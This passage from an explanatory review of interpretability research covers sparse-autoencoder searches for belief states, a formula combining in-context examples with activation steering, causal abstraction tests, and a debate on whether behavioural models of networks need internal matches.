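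In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for belief states without planting any, and found 13 groups of features with a suitable shape. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled control groups passed this test, but all three would fail 23% of the time even if control groups passed as often as the real ones. Only one of the five also responded to intervention, with a score of 0.42, while the control groups scored up to 0.36. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary. So far, the evidence for belief states is much stronger for artificial sequences than for natural text.

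### Steering as a change of prior

Several of the researchers behind the coin-flip study later combined a behavioural model with interventions. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of changing a language model's behaviour, putting examples in the prompt and activation steering. Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations in one layer. The researchers made each vector by averaging the activations for answers that showed a behaviour and subtracting the average for answers that did not.

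They proposed that examples add evidence for a concept, while steering changes its prior. Because Bayes's rule multiplies the two, their effects should add up on a logarithmic scale:

log odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1 − α)

N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The starting log odds are b, and a sets how much each unit of steering changes them. γ sets the weight of the evidence, and α describes how quickly the value of extra examples declines.

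Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1 / (1 − α))

Suppose b is −6, a is 2, γ is 1 and α is 0.5 (invented values). Without steering, the language model needs 36 examples. With m at 1 it needs 16, and with m at 2 it needs 4. Steering in the opposite direction, with m at −1, raises the number to 64.

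The main tests used five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions with answers that fitted the persona, then asked whether a new statement was something the language model would say. The fitting answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general tendency to say "Yes" could not explain the results.

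The researchers fitted the formula at some steering strengths and predicted behaviour at others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones, and the predicted values of N* correlated with the measured values at 0.97. The N* correlation is a stricter test, because a formula can achieve a high overall correlation just by separating probabilities near 0 from those near 1. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B gave similar results, with N* correlations of 0.91 and 0.97. The formula also worked for Llama 3.1 70B and for a task in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

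These are good predictions from four parameters, and they support the claim that the two effects add. They are weaker evidence that steering changes a prior, because a fixed piece of extra evidence would raise the log odds by the same amount and give the same formula. Bigelow and colleagues call it a change in the prior because it should be the same for every prompt. If steering instead made each example more persuasive, it would change γ, and the effect of steering would grow with the number of examples.

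The formula also stops holding under very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards 50% whatever the prompt contained. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some language models, such as Phi-4-mini. The formula describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers. The researchers can change a network's answers, but they leave open how and where it calculates the evidence from its examples, which is one of the terms in the formula.

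### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a stricter test of whether a simple model describes a network. Researchers match each variable in the simple model to a part of the network, then check whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the mathematical theory.

*Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* (Budding and Zednik, 2024) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two, then adds the third. To test this, researchers could run the network on 2 + 3 + 4 and on 5 + 1 + 6. They would then replace the activations that supposedly hold 2 + 3 in the first run with those that supposedly hold 5 + 1 in the second. If the hypothesis is right, the first run should now give 6 + 4 = 10. If it still gives 9, either those activations don't hold the sum or the network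 doesn't use them.

Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention and repeat it with many pairs of inputs. The percentage of swaps that produce the predicted result is the interchange intervention accuracy. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the simple model is an exact abstraction of the network if the accuracy is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) applies the same principle to networks trained on hidden Markov models. Besides being decodable, a proposed set of internal states must predict how the states follow one another in new data and have the right effects under intervention.

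Even a perfect score would not fully settle whether a network represents a posterior. A network that predicts coin flips just by counting heads and tails would pass when tested against a simple model that contains a posterior. If the prior is known, the counts and the posterior determine each other, so swapping one swaps the other. Whether to say that this network "represents" a posterior is partly a choice of words.

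### Is an internal match necessary?

Budding and Zednik argue that explanations of AI systems should reproduce behaviour and support interventions, because people need to be able to predict and control a system before they can trust it. For example, a bank needs to predict whether a credit-scoring system will treat women and men equally, and a car maker needs to know what to change if a vision system fails to detect cyclists.

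According to Budding and Zednik, methods that study only behaviour can produce a plausible but false explanation. For example, pointy ears might seem to explain why a network labels a picture "cat" when the network relies on something else. Methods that study only the internal parts may identify a unit that responds to ears without predicting what the whole network will do. Budding and Zednik therefore want cognitive models constrained by both behaviour and internal structure. They see causal abstraction as a promising example, though they doubt whether it will scale to large networks.

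On the opposing view, a behavioural model can be useful without matching anything inside the network. A Bayesian model at Marr's computational level does not imply that the network stores a prior, and McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted errors on ciphers without claiming that it does. Budding and Zednik themselves accept that behavioural methods help when a system is very complex or its developer keeps it private.

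Controlling a model's behaviour does not always require access to its internals either. In the light puzzle, Ren and colleagues changed where a chain of language models ended up by filtering the examples passed along it, without intervening on any activations.

The disagreement is easier to resolve for particular claims than in general. Testing the Bayesian model on new prompts gives more direct evidence that it can predict the network's answers to them than finding its variables inside the network does. An internal match matters more for predicting the effects of editing the activations, or for choosing between sets of goals that would produce the same answers.

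### Iterated learning and the Rational Speech Act model

The activation experiments described here examine topics, hidden states, personas and labels, and none tests a quantity specific to iterated learning or RSA. The earlier studies of chains, reference games and politeness estimated their priors, α and utility weights from answers or token probabilities, so only behavioural evidence supports those estimates.

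Steering could provide a test for iterated learning. In the earlier example, hypothesis A has a prior of 0.7. If steering multiplies the prior odds by 1.5, the prior becomes 0.78. If researchers steer each learner while it infers a hypothesis, but not while it produces data, chains of samplers should settle at 0.78 instead of 0.70. Chains of maximisers should stay at 0.5.

The RSA parameter α would be a poor one to test first, because any intervention that acted like a lower sampling temperature would raise α, whether or not the network models a listener.

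The literal listener can be used to make a more specific prediction. In the game with the blue square, blue circle and green square, the word "circle" fits only one object. Suppose researchers found activations that encoded this and changed them so that "circle" also seemed to fit the green square. If the speaker uses those activations as RSA describes, then with α at 1 and no word costs, it should say "blue" for the blue circle half the time, up from a third.
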